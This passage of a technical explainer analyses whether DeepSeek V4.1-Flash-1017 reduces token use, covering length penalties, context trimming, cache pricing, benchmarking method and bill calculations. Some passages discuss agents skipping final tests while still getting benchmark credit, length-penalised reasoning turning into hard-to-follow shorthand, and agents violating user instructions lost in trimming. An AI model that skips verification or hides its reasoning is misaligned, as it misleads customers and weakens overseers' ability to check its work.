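Other methods vary how the software picks each token. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. An adaptive sampler might lower the temperature while the model copies code and raise it while the model generates ideas. This doesn't directly reduce the number of tokens, because each step still produces one, but different word choices may lead to a longer or shorter text. According to vLLM's guide, DeepSeek's published scores for the model come from runs at a fixed temperature of 1.0, so they don't depend on adaptive sampling.

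The phrase could also refer to speculative decoding with a variable number of drafted tokens, which V4.1-Flash does through DSpark. DSpark drafts five tokens at a time and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one. A scheduler then sets how many to check, based on those estimates and the server load. Varying that number affects speed but not the token count.

Early stopping is the only one of these methods that reliably lowers the bill. It is a feature of the serving software, so it could not have come with the new weights alone. DeepSeek could have added it to its own API, but nothing in its announcements suggests that it did. Anyone who runs both sets of weights on the same software can rule out early stopping as the explanation.

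### What is known about 1017's training

DeepSeek names only one training method for 1017, reinforcement learning with self-feedback, and does not link it to shorter outputs. Any explanation of how the outputs became shorter must therefore be inferred from the September version.

DeepSeek probably penalized length again when training 1017, since the model accepts the same effort numbers as the September version, which learned to follow them through a length penalty. DeepSeek could have shortened the outputs further just by raising k₀, the constant that sets the overall strength of the penalty. Raising k₀ has the same effect as lowering the effort number. If τ were 25, for instance, doubling k₀ would make the penalty at effort 100 equal to the old penalty at about effort 83.

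The benchmark scores suggest that DeepSeek changed more than the effort setting. V4.1-Flash-1017 scores higher than the September version at maximum effort, whereas lowering the effort generally reduces scores, so at least some of the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the training. If only the effort setting had changed, the token saving would be of little value, because customers could have had it in September by choosing a lower setting.

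The technical report describes one method that may have contributed. DeepSeek merged the weights from separate reinforcement learning runs, which had used different harnesses or configurations, and started the next run from the result. It credits this with gains in performance and token efficiency but does not quantify either. Better judgement can also shorten outputs. A model that opens the right file first has less to reason about than one that tries four others, even if training never penalized it for length.

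Outputs can also shrink by accident. DeepSeek generates training samples continuously and updates the model whenever enough have finished. Short answers finish first, so they dominate the early batches, and a model trained on those batches could learn to be too brief. DeepSeek can discard some early short samples to prevent this.

Another part of the training may increase total token use. For Agent Team mode, in which a lead agent hands work to helpers, DeepSeek rewarded the September version for delegating and finishing sooner. It calculated the time from the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another. If three helpers each write 10,000 tokens in parallel, that chain contains 10,000 tokens, but the customer pays for 30,000. This reward could therefore shorten a task's running time while raising its cost. DeepSeek does not say whether it used the same reward for 1017.

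Early outside evidence suggests that 1017 still writes a lot at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* reports that the model generated 210 million output tokens on its Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 140 million for open-weight models of similar size. DeepSeek promised only that outputs would be shorter than before, so this result doesn't contradict its claim. But if 1017 had halved its output on these tasks, the September version would have generated about 420 million tokens, three times the median. A count for the September version on the same edition of the index would show whether output fell by that much.

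### What shorter reasoning can cost

DeepSeek's effort measurements suggest that the model needs its reasoning to solve hard problems, so shortening it can lower accuracy. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 improved the average score on the eight reasoning benchmarks by 9.2 points, but more than half of the total gain came from MathArena Apex, which rose 40.3 points. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only 1.3 points, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose 2.6. A customer could cut the reasoning by half for routine questions and see almost no difference, but would lose many correct answers on research-level mathematics.

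The saving on hard problems is also smaller than it looks. On MathArena Apex, the model used 29,100 tokens per attempt at effort 25 but solved only about one problem in four, so each correct answer took 115,000 tokens. At effort 100, each attempt took three times as many tokens, but each correct answer took 131,000, only 14 per cent more. Low effort might also not produce as many correct answers for the same money, since some problems may stay unsolved however often the model tries. On DeepSWE, however, effort 100 took about 2.2 times as many output tokens per solved task as effort 25, assuming the overall ratio of 2.5 in output tokens applies there. Low effort does save money on such tasks if the customer can cheaply detect the extra failures.

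These figures come from a single model that had already been trained with a length penalty, and they show what happens when a customer asks that model to reason less. Measuring how much the penalty itself hurt performance would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without one. A new version could still reason less and solve more, as DeepSeek reports for 1017. The risk with 1017 is that an improved average hides a loss on one kind of hard task.

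Skipped checks are a particular concern for agents. DeepSeek found that the effort setting controls how much an agent explores and verifies over a whole task, as well as how much it reasons within a turn. The lowest effort setting lowered scores by 8.2 points on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Part of that loss may come from missed checks, though DeepSeek did not separate them from weaker reasoning. Checking can be worth the extra tokens, as it seems to have been for the puzzle game in the hands-on test of the preview.

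Benchmark scores probably understate the risk of an agent skipping tests to write less. An agent that repairs a program without doing a final test run still gets credit for solving the task if the repair happens to work. In ordinary use there are no hidden tests to run afterwards, so the agent's own check may be the only one. Cutting repeated thoughts is harmless, but if the agent runs fewer tests, the customer has to do the checking.

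Shorter reasoning may also be less useful to people who read it to find out why an agent deleted a file or how it reached a figure. A length penalty applies equally to all reasoning tokens, so it discourages a sentence that explains a step as much as one that repeats it. The model could learn to leave out explanations it doesn't need to reach the answer, or to write in a shorthand that is hard to follow. DeepSeek's benchmarks score results and would not detect either change. Readers who depend on the reasoning would have to compare samples from both versions, and might reasonably pay more for reasoning they can follow.

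## How an agent can send less context

Most of an agent's tokens are input, because the harness resends the history every turn. The harness can reduce that input by deleting or summarising parts of the history. The accounts that credit 1017 with "dynamic context trimming" and "task-aware compression" seem to describe something like this. However, trimming a long history can easily cost more than it saves at DeepSeek's prices.

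### Ways to trim the history

The simplest method is to delete the oldest messages once the history passes a set length. A more selective method deletes only old tool results, such as the contents of a file that the agent opened 30 turns ago, and leaves a short placeholder. The history still includes the call that opened the file and what the agent did next. A third method, called compaction, replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by a model.

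"Dynamic context trimming" is not a standard term, but it could describe any of these methods when the harness applies them during a task. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared them in nearly 35,000 agent runs with three open-weight models, none from DeepSeek. The study kept the harness and tasks fixed and varied what the harness removed, when, and how much. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 100 repairs of real software faults. Input cost and running time are relative to runs with the full history.

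| Method | Tasks solved | Input bill | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 53.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clear old tool results when the history gets long | 53.7% | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Clear an old tool result before every call | 51.3% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Clear old tool results, then summarise | 52.0% | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Summarise the whole history | 42.0% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

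Clearing old tool results when the history got long cut total tokens by 43 per cent and the input bill by 29 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. Summarising the whole history cut total tokens by 41 per cent but the input bill by only 7 per cent, and the agent's success rate was 11 percentage points lower.

Trimming did worse on command-line tasks. With the same model, 11 of the 12 methods lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points, and some runs took 20 to 80 per cent longer despite using a third of the tokens. Tool results were larger in these tasks, so the history filled up again quickly. A harness that deleted the oldest messages had to do so about nine times per run, compared with fewer than two in the software repairs.

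The harm is probably smaller in ordinary use, because these tests began trimming at only 15,000 tokens for the repairs and 3,000 for the command-line tasks. According to Satish and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI starts trimming when the context window, the most text the model can accept, is half full. Claude Code starts when a window of a million tokens is 97 per cent full. On a subset of 25 repairs in the tests, raising the trimming threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens increased the success rate with summaries from 50.7 to 62.7 per cent.

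Some systems let the model decide when to trim its context. In *Active Context Compression* (2026), this reduced token use by 18 to 57 per cent on four of five programming tasks but more than doubled it on the fifth, which involved repeated small refinements. The savings were largest when the agent had to explore a lot of code before changing it. Five tasks are too few to predict an average saving.

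### Compressing a prompt to suit the task

Prompt compression usually removes individual tokens from a text rather than whole messages. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) describes a well-known method, LLMLingua. A small language model estimates how predictable each token is, and the program removes the predictable ones on the assumption that they carry little information. A later version uses a classifier trained to recognise the tokens a task needs.

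"Task-aware compression" means adjusting the amount of compression to the task. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) uses a threshold for each type of task. For code, quality drops sharply when less than about 60 per cent of the prompt remains. The method also predicts the quality of the result and stops compressing when the prediction falls below a set minimum. Mathematics is harder to compress than code. For example, removing one digit from a word problem can change the answer, even if the sentence still reads just as naturally.

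Compressors that remove single tokens suit long documents better than an agent's history. *AGORA* (2026) tested two families of them on agents, and scores fell to 0.05 or less in all 17 settings. The compressors damaged the exact format that tool calls have to follow. If DeepSeek had applied this kind of compression to agents' requests, users would probably have noticed broken tool calls before a smaller bill.

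*Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a gentler approach, in which a small model on the customer's computer rewrites the prompt before sending it. The small model is instructed to remove repetition but keep file paths, variable names, error messages and numbers unchanged. It can shorten a coding agent's standing instructions from 3,000–8,000 tokens to about 400. The rewritten prompt may still lack a detail that the larger model needs.

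### Why new weights are not enough

The model itself cannot remove text from a request, so trimming has to happen in the harness, in DeepSeek's service, or in a program between the two. Even when the model chooses what to delete, as in *Active Context Compression*, other software has to delete it.

New weights can still reduce input in other ways. A better model might open two files instead of six, or read 50 lines of a log instead of all of it. These savings would show up as fewer or smaller tool results, whereas trimmed text appears in one request and is missing from the next. A better model might also write better summaries, since harnesses often use the same model for the task and the summary.

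Changing the harness alone can greatly reduce token use. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Harness Raises Coding Test Success as Token Use Falls 87.93%* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers changed how DeepSeek Harness handled context and decisions. Token use per task fell by 88 per cent, and the share of problems solved rose from 71 to 86 per cent. The test used 98 problems from HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. A model can often write one in a single reply, so an agent has plenty of unnecessary work to cut. The researchers also changed the rules for finishing a task, which may account for some of the saving.

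DeepSeek Harness already compacts the history by default, using a plugin that summarises it with a language model, and developers can replace this plugin, according to *AgentFrame v3 · 先明 (Xianming)*, a third-party extension. DeepSeek recommends version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later for 1017, but its release note mentions no new trimming or compression feature. A change in the harness could still be a cause of lower token use, but there is no evidence that this version made one.

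Users can check whether the new version of DeepSeek Harness leaves out more of the history by running the same task on the old and new versions with the same model, then comparing the logs. The harness logs everything the model sees, which DeepSeek says includes system prompts, reasoning, tool results and every addition to the context.

### Old reasoning stays in the history

*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4-Flash keeps its full reasoning history during tool use, even after the user sends a new message. DeepSeek-V3.2 discarded old reasoning that it had already acted on.

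V4.1-Flash appears to work the same way on the API. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation page tells developers whose requests include tools to send all the reasoning back in every later request. DeepSeek's sample code for `deepseek-flash`, the API name that now serves 1017, adds each complete reply to the history. A harness that follows these instructions can't remove old reasoning while keeping the rest of each message.

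Shorter reasoning also reduces later input if the harness sends the reasoning back. At off-peak prices, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost 0.06 cents to generate. Sending them back in 20 later calls, once as cache misses and 19 times as hits, costs about another 0.02 cents. Avoiding those tokens would therefore save about 0.08 cents, about a quarter of it on input.

### How trimming conflicts with the cache

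Suppose an agent has a context of 100,000 tokens, all in the cache, and the harness removes 40,000 from the beginning. The remaining 60,000 no longer match the stored text, so the next call costs 0.9 cents in cache misses instead of 0.03 cents in cache hits. Each later call saves 0.012 cents because it sends 40,000 fewer cached tokens, so the cut pays for itself only after about 73 more calls.

In general, the number of further calls needed to break even is

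N = 49 × S ÷ X − 1,

where X is the number of tokens removed and S is the number that come after the cut and need processing again. A miss costs 50 times as much as a hit, so each token in S costs an extra 49 hits on the next call. That call and every later one save X hits. The result is the same at peak and off-peak prices, because DeepSeek doubles both rates.

The table applies the formula to different cuts in a context of 100,000 tokens.

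| Tokens removed | Tokens after the cut | Further calls to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90,000 | 440 |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 73 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 24 |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 6 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 12 |

Frequent small cuts near the beginning are the worst choice, because each one saves little but causes a cache miss for nearly the whole history. This is probably why clearing one tool result before every call saved only 5 per cent of the input bill in the test by Satish and colleagues. One deep cut is much cheaper. They cite a study of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions in which the median compaction removed 73 per cent of the context. At DeepSeek's prices, a cut that deep would break even after 18 calls, before counting the cost of writing a summary.

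That cost depends on how the harness asks for the summary. Suppose it replaces 90,000 of the 100,000 tokens with a 5,000-token summary. If it adds the request to the end of the existing conversation, the history comes from the cache. The summary then costs about 0.33 cents and breaks even after 15 further calls. If the harness instead pastes the history into a new request with different opening instructions, the history counts as cache misses. The summary then costs about 1.65 cents and breaks even after 67 calls.

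*Local-Splitter* includes a mode that compresses the whole history again before every call, which is even harder to justify. If this reduced 100,000 cached tokens to 40,000 uncached ones, each call would cost 0.6 cents instead of 0.03 cents. The mode would save money only if it shrank the text to under 2,000 tokens.

Studies that use other prices can make trimming look better than it would be on DeepSeek's API. Satish and colleagues assumed that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, while on DeepSeek's API it costs a fiftieth. At their ratio, the cut from 100,000 tokens to 60,000 would break even after 13 calls instead of 73. Some V4.1-Flash customers do pay that ratio. The hosting company Baseten charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million cached ones, according to Merge's price list. Another host, DeepInfra, charges $0.14 and $0.0042, so the same cut would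 break even after 48 calls there.

Harness developers can also avoid changing the beginning of the context. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026) reports that Harness 0.1.5 can update the system prompt while keeping the existing cache.

### When trimming is worth it

When the context window is full, a harness has to trim the context or stop. V4.1-Flash accepts up to a million tokens, so many tasks never reach the limit. For example, the invented 20-turn task from earlier ends with a context of 48,000 tokens. Very long tasks can fill the window, though. For one security benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, DeepSeek chose Claude Code as the harness specifically for its compaction.

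Trimming can also help if old material distracts the model. An agent that has abandoned three wrong explanations for a fault may do better without 50,000 tokens of notes on them. In the Qwen repairs, with each trimming method, the agent solved between two and seven of the 47 tasks it failed with its full history. Some of those gains may be due to chance, because an agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on another.

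Cuts near the end of the text cost little because few tokens follow them. Shortening a tool result before sending it for the first time is even better. If a test produces a log of 10,000 tokens and the harness sends only the 1,000 that describe the failure, it saves 0.135 cents on the next call and leaves the cache intact. However, the omitted part of the log may contain the cause of the failure.

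The cache may also have expired. DeepSeek guarantees that it keeps the main part of the stored cache for at least 72 hours, so an agent that resumes work the next morning should still get cache hits. After a longer break, the whole history may count as cache misses, in which case trimming it before resuming would lower the cost immediately.

### Signs that trimming has gone wrong

The clearest sign of cutting too much is an agent that keeps opening files it has already read. Rereading a file makes sense if it has changed, but repeated reads just after a cut suggest that the harness removed something the agent still needed. Rereading a file at the cache-miss price costs as much as keeping it in the cache for 50 calls, and the extra tool call also adds output. In the test by Satish and colleagues, agents made 10 to 27 per cent more calls with methods that cleared a tool result at every step.

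Agents can also lose instructions when their context is cut. The harness in that test always kept the system prompt and the original task, but a user may add a condition later, such as an order not to change the database. If the summary omits that condition, the agent may violate it many turns later with no sign that anything is missing. Users can test for this by giving a harmless instruction early in a long task, such as a rule for naming files, and checking whether the agent still follows it after the context is cut.

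Repeated work is harder to spot because it looks like progress. If the harness deletes the record of a failed repair, the agent may try the same repair again. Keeping the latest messages word for word and summarising only the older ones seems to help. Compared with summarising everything, this raised the success rate on software repairs in all three models, by 6.7 to 8.7 points.

Average scores can hide these failures. When the harness cleared tool results and then summarised the rest, Qwen solved 52 of the 100 repairs in at least two of three attempts, compared with 53 with the full history. But it no longer solved eight of the tasks it had solved with the full history, and it solved seven new ones. A customer whose work resembled those eight tasks would be worse off.

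Some tools make lost material easier to recover. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) for its Adaptive Token Compressor describe an experimental feature that replaces large old tool results with short notes on how to get them back. The feature can also keep the earlier text of files that the agent later changed. That text may be the only copy of the old version in the agent's context, and reopening the file would show only the new one.

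## Measuring the change on your own tasks

A customer can find out how many tokens 1017 saves by running the same tasks on both versions, counting the tokens and checking the results. The September version is difficult to get because `deepseek-flash` now calls 1017. The customer also has to keep everything else the same, including the harness and the output limit, or other changes could affect the result.

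### Finding a September baseline

The easiest baseline to get is the customer's own API logs from 10 September to 17 October. Each log entry names only `deepseek-flash`, so the customer has to use its date to tell which version answered. Comparing average token use in September and November gives weak evidence, because the work has probably changed. If the logs include the original prompts and files, rerunning the same tasks on 1017 is much better.

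The customer can avoid bias by rerunning a random sample of old tasks rather than the ones that used the most tokens. An agent's token use varies from run to run, so the tasks with the highest use in an old log are partly the ones where the agent happened to go wrong. Those tasks would tend to use fewer tokens the second time even on the same model. Old logs also tend to hold only one run of each task, often from an earlier version of the harness.

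Running both sets of open weights on one server gives the cleanest comparison, since the software and settings can be identical. This takes at least 614 gigabytes of GPU memory by vLLM's estimate, which a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips provides. The test isolates the effect of the new weights but misses anything DeepSeek does in its own service, where the cache may also behave differently. For AMD chips, vLLM's guide includes a benchmark command that accepts drafted tokens at a preset rate instead of checking them against the main model. That is fine for measuring speed, but the length of the resulting text isn't a valid measurement. Setting `EVAL_ONLY=true` restores the check.

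The third option is to use another host. On 1 December, OpenRouter listed 25 companies serving the September version, separately from 1017. On TAU-Bench, a test of agents that use tools, OpenRouter showed scores from 71.4 to 76.7 per cent depending on the host. Some of that spread may be chance, but it is nearly twice the gain that DeepSeek reported for 1017 on DeepSWE. Comparing the September version on one host with 1017 on DeepSeek's API could therefore reflect differences between the hosts as much as between the versions. It is safer to run both versions on the same host, and to pin that host in the request, because OpenRouter otherwise chooses one. A few extra runs of 1017 on DeepSeek's API will then show how much the host affects the results.

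Token counts are more useful than costs from another host. Judging from OpenRouter's price data, the share of input read from the cache ranged from 31 to 96 per cent across hosts, and the average input price from 0.7 to 21 cents per million tokens. The hosts have different customers, which presumably explains part of the gap. Someone who plans to stay with DeepSeek can estimate their costs by applying DeepSeek's prices to the measured tokens, using the share of cache hits from their own DeepSeek logs.

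### Settings to keep the same

Both model versions need the same harness version, system prompt, tools and starting files. The files have to be reset before every run, or the agent may find its fix from an earlier run. If the task involves web searches, saved copies of the pages prevent the results from changing between runs.

The output limit is easy to overlook because its default depends on the other settings. DeepSeek's developer reference page, *Chat Completions API*, lists defaults of 8K tokens without reasoning, 64K with reasoning and 128K at maximum effort. Customers can raise the limit to 384K. Other hosts may set lower limits. Merge's price list shows 64K for Telnyx and 384K for the rest, apparently the longest output each allows. DeepSeek allowed at least 256K for its published scores, so a test at maximum effort should allow at least that much.

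Comparisons have to match reasoning effort by number, because DeepSeek's API and vLLM use the same names for different levels. The API also treats some different names as the same level. DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the Chinese edition of its guide to reasoning, shows that "medium" and "xhigh" both become "high", so a customer who tested "medium" against "high" would be using the same setting for both.

When reasoning is on, DeepSeek's API ignores the sampling temperature without returning an error, so setting it to zero, as testers often do, does not make runs more repeatable. The API applies `top_p`, which excludes the least likely tokens, only between 0.95 and 1.0. Its default is 1.0, but DeepSeek used 0.95 for its published scores. Both settings work on a private server, so the tester should use a temperature of 1.0 and the same `top_p` for both versions.

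The cache can also make repeated runs of a task cost less than the first. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* guide, which predates V4.1, explains that the service stores each request up to the end of the user's input. A second run of the same task starts with exactly the same text, so even its first call can be a cache hit. In the invented 20-turn task, a cache hit on the 10,000-token opening would cut the bill by about a tenth. The API's `user_id` field can keep caches separate, so giving each run a new value should start each run with nothing cached.

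### Reading the usage fields

Every complete response from the API includes a `usage` record with the token counts. The table lists the current field names in DeepSeek's Chat Completions format.

| Field | What it counts |
|---|---|
| `prompt_tokens` | All input, the sum of hits and misses |
| `prompt_cache_hit_tokens` | Input read from the cache |
| `prompt_cache_miss_tokens` | Input processed afresh |
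| `completion_tokens` | All output, including reasoning |
| `completion_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens` | The reasoning part of the output |
| `server_tool_use` | Web searches and page fetches, if there were any |

Subtracting reasoning tokens from `completion_tokens` leaves the tokens in answers and tool calls. This split shows whether 1017 reasons less, answers more briefly, or both. However, if the optional safety review, available to customers since November, is set to "high", its tokens also count as output. Turning on that setting partway through a comparison would make the newer version look wordier.

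The tester should add up these fields over every call in a task, including calls by sub-agents and calls that summarise the history. The number of calls is also worth recording because it has a large effect on input. With streaming, where the API sends its reply piece by piece, the totals arrive in the last piece. If the connection breaks before then, the log has no count for that call. Saving `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the configuration behind the API, also helps, because runs before and after a change in it may not be comparable.

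Other services may leave out fields or define them differently. LOSTMSU (2026), in *How do I use prefix caching with DeepSeek V4 Pro?*, reported that Microsoft's Azure returned no cache hit or miss counts for DeepSeek's larger model in one API format, and zero cached tokens in another, even though the requests repeated a long opening. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported 758 input tokens and 102 output tokens but a total of 1,725. The missing 865 were probably reasoning tokens, in which case the output count left out about nine-tenths of the output. On DeepSeek's API, input and output add up to `total_tokens`, so checking that sum is a quick test of any other host.

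### Running and comparing the tasks

The tasks should be a random sample of the customer's real work, including tasks that failed. A reasonable start is 30 tasks, each run three times on each version, for a total of 180 runs. That would cost $36 at about 20 cents a run, the average for 1017 in DeepSeek's DeepSWE chart.

Repeated runs matter because the same model can write 6,000 tokens on one attempt and 12,000 on the next. If the standard deviation between runs of a task is 40 per cent of the average, then with three runs on each version, the measured ratio for that task has a standard error of about 33 per cent, which is too large to conclude much from. Over 30 tasks of similar size, the error in the overall ratio falls to about 6 per cent. Once each task has a few runs, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs, because it also covers more kinds of work.

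The comparison should pair the results by task. If aᵢ is the average number of tokens that the September version used on task i, and bᵢ is the average for 1017, then the ratio for that task is bᵢ ÷ aᵢ. Two summaries of the pairs are useful:

- the ratio of totals, which is the sum of all the bᵢ divided by the sum of all the aᵢ;
- the median of the per-task ratios.

The median describes a typical task, and the ratio of totals shows the change in overall use. The two can be very different, as in this invented test of five tasks.

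| Task | September version, output tokens | 1017, output tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Explain an error | 4,000 | 1,800 | 0.45 |
| Write a unit test | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.50 |
| Fix a small fault | 8,000 | 4,800 | 0.60 |
| Move a program to a new database | 180,000 | 183,400 | 1.02 |
| Total | 200,000 | 194,000 | 0.97 |

Measured by the median ratio of 0.50, 1017 halved the output on a typical task, but total output fell by only 3 per cent because the database task accounts for nine-tenths of it. Even if the other four tasks had needed no output, the total would have fallen by only 8 per cent. A customer who pays for all five should budget with the ratio of totals. If the sample contains more or fewer long tasks than the customer's usual work, the customer needs to weight each task to correct for that.

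Averaging the per-task ratios is a mistake. If output halves on one task and doubles on another of equal size, the average ratio is 1.25, which suggests that 1017 writes 25 per cent more. Swapping the two versions also gives 1.25, which suggests that the other version writes 25 per cent more.

A bootstrap interval shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the sample. A short program draws five tasks at random from the five in the table, allowing repeats, and calculates the ratio of totals. It does this 10,000 times, sorts the results and discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. The remaining range here is about 0.48 to 1.01. About a third of the draws leave out the database task, and in those draws output falls by roughly half. The test is therefore compatible with anything from a halving to no saving, and five tasks are too few for the interval itself to be reliable.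 The customer needs more tasks, especially long ones.

The program should draw whole tasks, with all their runs on both versions, rather than individual runs. Ten runs of each of five tasks give 50 results but cover only five tasks, so treating the results as independent would make the interval much too narrow.

### Cost per solved task

A version that gives up early can write very little, so the test also has to record whether each task succeeded. The tester should decide what counts as success before the first run. For code, success could mean passing a set of tests that the agent cannot see. For written work, a person could mark the results without knowing which version produced them.

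The measure that combines the two is

cost per solved task = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of tasks solved.

The total should include failed attempts, because leaving them out makes a version whose failures are long and expensive look better than it is. When the tester runs each task three times to reduce noise, each run counts as a separate task here, but a retry that the harness makes after a failed attempt counts as part of the same task.

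Suppose the September version attempts 100 tasks at 10 cents each, 6 cents for output and 4 cents for input, and solves 80. Each solved task costs 12.5 cents. A new version uses the same input but writes half as much output, so an attempt costs 7 cents. If it also solves 80, the cost per solved task falls to 8.75 cents, a saving of 30 per cent. If it solves only 56, each solved task costs 12.5 cents again, and if it solves 50, the cost rises to 14 cents.

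Counting API charges alone, the new version could lose a good deal of accuracy and still cost less per solved task. That changes if someone has to deal with the failures. If each failure takes a minute of a worker's time at $30 an hour, it adds 50 cents. The September version then costs 25 cents per solved task, counting its 20 failures. The new version costs the same if it solves 76 tasks, so a drop of four percentage points cancels the savings from halving the output. If it solves 72, it costs 29 cents per solved task.

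A drop of that size is much harder to detect than a change in length. A tester would need about 1,700 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a success rate of 76 per cent from one of 80 per cent. Comparing the versions on the same tasks reduces that number somewhat. With only 90 runs of each version, a tester might find a clear fall in tokens and "no significant difference" in success, yet miss a loss that outweighs the saving. Testers can guard against this by first calculating the break-even success rate, then checking whether the results rule out rates below it. They can also read the failed runs, since even a few failures of a new kind are informative.

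### Common errors and their signs

Counting cut-off outputs as short can distort the comparison between versions. The API marks outputs that reach the token limit with a `finish_reason` of `length`. Suppose the September version ran on a private server with a 256K limit and wrote 90,000 tokens. The same output from 1017 would stop at about 65,500 tokens under the API's 64K default, so it would look 27 per cent shorter but contain no answer. A limit that applies to both versions can also hide a real saving. If the September version and 1017 would have written 120,000 and 60,000 tokens, a 64K limit cuts off only the first, and the measured saving falls from 50 per cent to 8 per cent. The tester should raise the limit and repeat the runs that reached it. The values `insufficient_system_resource` and `aborted` also mark outputs that stopped early.

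Some harnesses retry a failed call but log only the successful attempt. If a third of the tasks include a discarded attempt as long as the successful one, true output is a third higher than the logged output. A gap between the log and the usage on DeepSeek's bill for the same period is a sign of missing retries.

Customers who upgraded DeepSeek Harness along with the model may credit the model with savings that came from the harness. They can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of model and harness. In a hypothetical example, the old harness uses 100,000 tokens with the September version and 90,000 with 1017, while the new harness uses 60,000 and 54,000. A customer who compared only the old setup with the new one would credit 1017 with a 46 per cent saving. In fact, 1017 reduces token use by 10 per cent with either harness, and the new harness reduces it by 40 per cent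 with either model. If input tokens fall on the first call, before the model has written anything, the harness is probably the cause.

**Comparing different effort settings.** If the newer run used a lower effort setting, reasoning tokens fall sharply on every kind of task, often with lower scores on the hardest ones. A real improvement in the model could look similar at first, so the tester has to check the effort setting in the requests. On a private server, the line at the front of the system prompt shows the effort number the model received.

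**Comparing tokens from different tokenizers.** The September version and 1017 split text into tokens in the same way, but a model from another company may not. If one model needs 1,500 tokens for a text and another needs 1,200 for the same text, the second appears to write 20 per cent less. The tester can detect this difference by comparing the number of characters per token on identical text. When tokenizers differ, the tester can compare length in characters and cost in money.

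## Calculating the bill at unchanged prices

Because token prices stayed the same, the saving from 1017 depends on how much of a customer's bill is for output tokens, and on whether agents also take fewer turns. In the agent example below, halving the output tokens saves 27 per cent of the bill if each turn gets shorter and 52 per cent if the agent takes half as many turns.

### The formula and a chat call

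DeepSeek multiplies each kind of token by its price, so the cost of a call or a whole task is

cost = (hits × hit price) + (misses × miss price) + (output tokens × output price).

At off-peak rates the three prices are $0.003, $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens. Web searches cost extra. DeepSeek's price list has no charge for writing to the cache, but some other companies do charge for it. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) studied agents in Claude Code, where writing a token to the cache cost 25 per cent more than ordinary input.

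If only the output changes, the saving is

fall in the bill = fall in output × output's share of the bill.

Suppose a chat user sends 2,000 uncached tokens, and the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input costs $0.0003 and the output $0.0024, for a total of $0.0027. Output makes up 89 per cent of the total, so halving the output lowers the bill by 44 per cent, to $0.0015.

The saving nearly disappears when the input is long and new. If the user sends a 100,000-token report and gets back 1,000 tokens, the call costs 1.56 cents, of which output is only 0.06 cents, so halving the output saves 2 per cent.

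### An agent's task

The next example is an invented agent task with a first message of 20,000 tokens and 50 turns. At each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns 2,000. The harness keeps all the text, and everything except the first message and the new tool results comes from the cache.

The table shows two ways to halve the output. The model can write 500 tokens at each of 50 turns, or 1,000 tokens at each of 25 turns.

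| | Original task | Half the output per turn | Half the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cache misses | 118,000 | 118,000 | 68,000 |
| Cache hits | 4,557,000 | 3,944,500 | 1,332,000 |
| Cost of output | 3.00 cents | 1.50 cents | 1.50 cents |
| Cost of misses | 1.77 cents | 1.77 cents | 1.02 cents |
| Cost of hits | 1.37 cents | 1.18 cents | 0.40 cents |
| Total | 6.14 cents | 4.45 cents | 2.92 cents |
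| Saving | – | 27% | 52% |

Output is 49 per cent of the original bill, so halving it should cut the bill by a little over 24 per cent. The other 3 percentage points of the saving come from fewer cache-hit tokens, because the harness has less old output to send back.

The example counts the model's own text as a cache hit when it first returns as input. According to DeepSeek's caching guide, the service stores the text up to the end of each input and each output. But storing it takes seconds, so if a tool finishes almost at once, the next call may arrive before the text is cached. If every output counted as a cache miss the first time it returned, as in the more cautious 20-turn example earlier, the original task would cost 6.9 cents. The savings would be 30 and 52 per cent, so this assumption matters little when comparing versions.

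Halving the turns saves so much partly because the agent also reads half as many tool results. If it instead read the same material in larger pieces, with 4,000 tokens from a tool at each of 25 turns, the bill would be 3.8 cents, a saving of 38 per cent.

### Why the number of turns matters

The harness resends what was added at the first turn 49 times, what was added at the second 48 times, and so on down to once, for a total of 1,225 resends. This total can also be found by writing the list of numbers forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the 49 columns adds up to 50, so the two lists together come to 49 × 50, and one list is half of that. The n(n − 1)/2 in the earlier formula for an agent's input comes from the same calculation, and is roughly half the square of n.

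Each turn adds 3,000 tokens, so the harness sends 3,000 × 1,225 = 3.675 million tokens of accumulated text. It also sends the 20,000-token opening 50 times, which adds another million. With 25 turns the sum is 300 instead of 1,225, so the accumulated text falls by about three-quarters, while the opening text only halves. Total input therefore grows a little more slowly than the square of the number of turns, but gets closer to that rate as tasks become longer.

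If B is the length of the first message, w what the model writes per turn and r what a tool returns, the three token counts are:

- output = n × w
- misses = B + (n − 1) × r
- hits = (n − 1) × (B + n(w + r)/2 − r)

Only the number of hits contains n squared. Hits are so cheap on DeepSeek's API that they don't dominate the bill until a task is very long. The next table shows this for the same kind of task at off-peak prices.

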